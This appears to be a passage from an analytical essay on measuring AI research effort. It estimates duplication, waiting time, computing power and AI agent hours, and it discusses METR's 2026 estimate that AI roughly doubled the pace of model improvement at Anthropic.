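Nobody has measured λ for AI, but there are good reasons to think it is below 1. *MACC* (2026) points out that researchers get credit for being first, which encourages them to keep results to themselves, so several groups test the same hypothesis. Researchers also seldom publish failed experiments, so other groups repeat them. Companies have an even stronger motive for secrecy. Anthropic redacted much of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by the outside evaluation group METR, to remove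 information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

*AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a small experiment on duplication, with AI agents in place of people. Three simulated laboratories working in parallel reached higher accuracy sooner than one working alone. They also cost $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and sometimes ran similar experiments before they could see one another's results.

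The largest body of evidence on human researchers comes from Lu and colleagues. They found that over half of all changes of subfield were moves into AI, and that mid-career researchers were the most likely to make this move. They also measured how narrow the field's attention was by taking the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculating the Gini coefficient of each year's keywords. The coefficient is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few make up nearly all of them. It stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, when the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared. It then rose to 0.33 within eight years.

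Crowding like this makes duplication more likely, but Lu and colleagues did not count repeated experiments, and two papers about Transformers can test different ideas. The figure for moves into AI also leaves out the people who left. If all the remaining changes of subfield were moves out of AI, the net gain over 35 years was only about 70,000 moves. The share of new terms in abstracts rose after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then fell back each time, so the crowds opened up new topics at first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports a similar narrowing across science. Researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrinks by nearly 5%.

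Some repetition is useful, since a second group may succeed where the first made a mistake. Researchers also duplicated work in 1960, when they learned of each other's projects through memos and meetings, whereas today anyone can search for a paper the day it appears. If the field had ten times as many people working on ten times as many topics, there might be no extra repetition. A λ of 0.75 is a reasonable guess, but 0.6 and 0.9 are equally defensible.

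### Research that has to wait

In 2023–26 the field did about 225,000 researcher-years of work a year. In 1956–73 it averaged about 170 full-time researchers, and a group that size would need about 1,300 years to match one year of that work. But over 1,300 years, those 170 people could run thousands of experiments in a row, using each result to design the next, which 225,000 people could not do in one year.

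The effect is easy to calculate for a single project. Suppose a project takes ten years, two of which people spend waiting for experiments to finish. With ten times as many people, it would take:

2 + 8 ÷ 10 = 2.8 years

Even an unlimited number of people could not finish the work in less than two years, so ten times as many people do not get ten years' work done in one year.

AI researchers have also had to wait for faster computers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, a training run that cost $1,000 in 2012 would have cost about $126 billion in 1966, and hiring more people would not have made it affordable. MIT's Project MAC was spending roughly $770,000 a year on AI at the time.

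The best argument for also considering calendar years is that computing became cheaper at a steady rate, so each year brought roughly the same percentage gain in the amount of computing that researchers could afford. A count of calendar years is therefore also a rough count of those gains, which a count of researcher-years leaves out entirely.

The argument has weakened since about 2012, because companies have paid to shorten the wait. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, mostly because of higher spending rather than cheaper chips. Falling prices alone would take about 3.4 years to produce one year of that growth. AI research also involves less waiting than many other fields. MacAskill expects extra research effort to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development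 or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Still, the largest training runs take weeks or months, and researchers often need the result of one before they can plan the next.

### Computers and software

A researcher can test far more ideas in a year in 2026 than in 1960. MIT's AI project in the late 1950s had a keypunch for putting programs onto cards, while a student in 2026 can download a working neural network and test a change to it the same afternoon. If each tested idea counts as an attempt at AGI, there is a case for counting a modern researcher-year as more effort.

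The difficulty is deciding how much more. The weight of 0.2 that Douglas and Verstyuk gave computing power comes from research companies, and their method gives about 0.45 for the American economy as a whole. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also gives computing a weight of about 0.45 in a model of progress at today's AI companies. Suppose each researcher spends as much on computing now as 60 years ago, after inflation, and gets 1.5 times as much for the money every year. Output per researcher would then be:

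- 130 times as high with a weight of 0.2;
- 57,000 times as high with a weight of 0.45.

Either figure would make the first decades of AI research count for almost nothing in the total, and the choice of figure matters more than all the errors in counting people.

Better tools may also just offset the growing difficulty of research. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that research productivity across the economy halved about every 13 years until the recent boost from language models. That is a 24-fold fall over 60 years, even though researchers' tools improved greatly. If AI followed the same pattern, a researcher-year in 2026 would produce a smaller percentage improvement than one in the 1960s.

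It therefore seems safer to treat computing power as a separate input. People who disagree about how to combine working time and computing power can still measure each one. Keeping them separate also avoids counting the same growth twice when a forecaster, like Davidson, already uses computing power to define a second kind of trial.

### Hours worked by AI agents

AI agents are harder to treat as equipment, because they plan work, write code and interpret results, which researchers used to do themselves. A series that counts only people leaves out the agents' work, but including it requires converting it into human time.

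A search Anthropic ran in 2026 shows how uncertain the conversion is. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how its AI, Claude, found an unknown group of enzymes in the DNA of viruses, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The work was biology, so it would not count towards a total for AI research, but agents that do AI research raise the same problems. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours and involved 949 agent sessions. Multiplying the two gives about 20,400 agent-hours. If an agent-hour equalled a human hour, that would be about ten working years of 2,000 hours each.

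This probably overstates how long the agents worked. They opened new tasks as they went, so the 949 sessions cannot all have lasted 21.5 hours. If sessions averaged two hours, the total would be about one working year. Many sessions were also for checking work, since a second agent reviewed each task. And 949 copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas. If the duplication formula applied to them with λ at 0.75, they would count as 171.

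Even the hours of a single agent are hard to define. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026), a case study of one investigator's agents, reports 580 active hours if each pause counts as activity for up to 30 minutes, and 674 if each counts for up to 60.

In other ways, ten years could be too low. The agents processed 215.6 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In ordinary English, that would be about 160 million words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute more than five working years to read. Agents often process the same text many times, though, so a person might have had much less to read. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, their paper on the search, that experts normally inspect such sequences themselves and cannot keep up with the growth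 of the databases.

One could instead ask how long people took to get the same result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that a biologist in Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. If two people worked on them full time, that was eight researcher-years. But the team may have learned much more in that time than the agents did in a day, and Anthropic did not know what the enzymes do.

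| Basis for the conversion | Human working years |
|---|---|
| Every session lasted 21.5 hours | 10 |
| Sessions lasted two hours on average | 1 |
| Time for a person to read as many words | 5 |
| Two people for four years | 8 |

### The speed-up at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how much AI speeds up research instead of counting agent-hours. METR tried this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on tasks with well-specified goals about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

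The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests of AI models. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also saw stronger evidence that it could not publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

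METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting the extra computing power as a separate cause lowers AI's share to less than half.

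These estimates can be converted into labour with Greenblatt's model, which gives labour a weight of 0.55. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate without it, so AI multiplied the rate by 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. The labour needed for that is:

1.67^(1 ÷ 0.55) = 2.5 times as much

Each researcher would then be doing the work of two and a half. On Tadepalli's figures it would be at most 1.7.

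The amount of code Anthropic's staff produce suggests a similar range. In the second quarter of 2026 they added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and the rest of their work did not speed up, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the output. Kwa settles on about 2.5, because some of the new code is less valuable. The figure could be about 2 if AI also writes longer code for the same purpose. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the method. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) likewise warned that measures of speed probably overstate value, since people take on extra tasks that are worth doing only because AI makes them quick.

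The effect on a worldwide series depends on how widely the speed-up has spread. If it applied only to the roughly 7,700 full-time researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a factor of 2.5 would add about 12,000 researcher-years in 2026, or 5% of the year's total. If it applied to everyone in the field, it would add about 340,000. Researchers outside those three companies can use public AI models, but they have less computing power and no access to unreleased models, so the true figure is probably well below 340,000.

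Even 340,000 would raise the total since 1956 by only 12%, because the speed-up is so recent. But total effort would grow by about 21% in 2026 instead of 8%, so a forecaster who counts percentage increases would count more than twice as many attempts that year.

The gap is likely to widen. MacAskill estimated in 2025 that the total cognitive work of AI systems was growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. People still matter a great deal, because AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Once it can, a company could do more research each year with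 fewer researchers, and a series based on headcount would show its effort falling.
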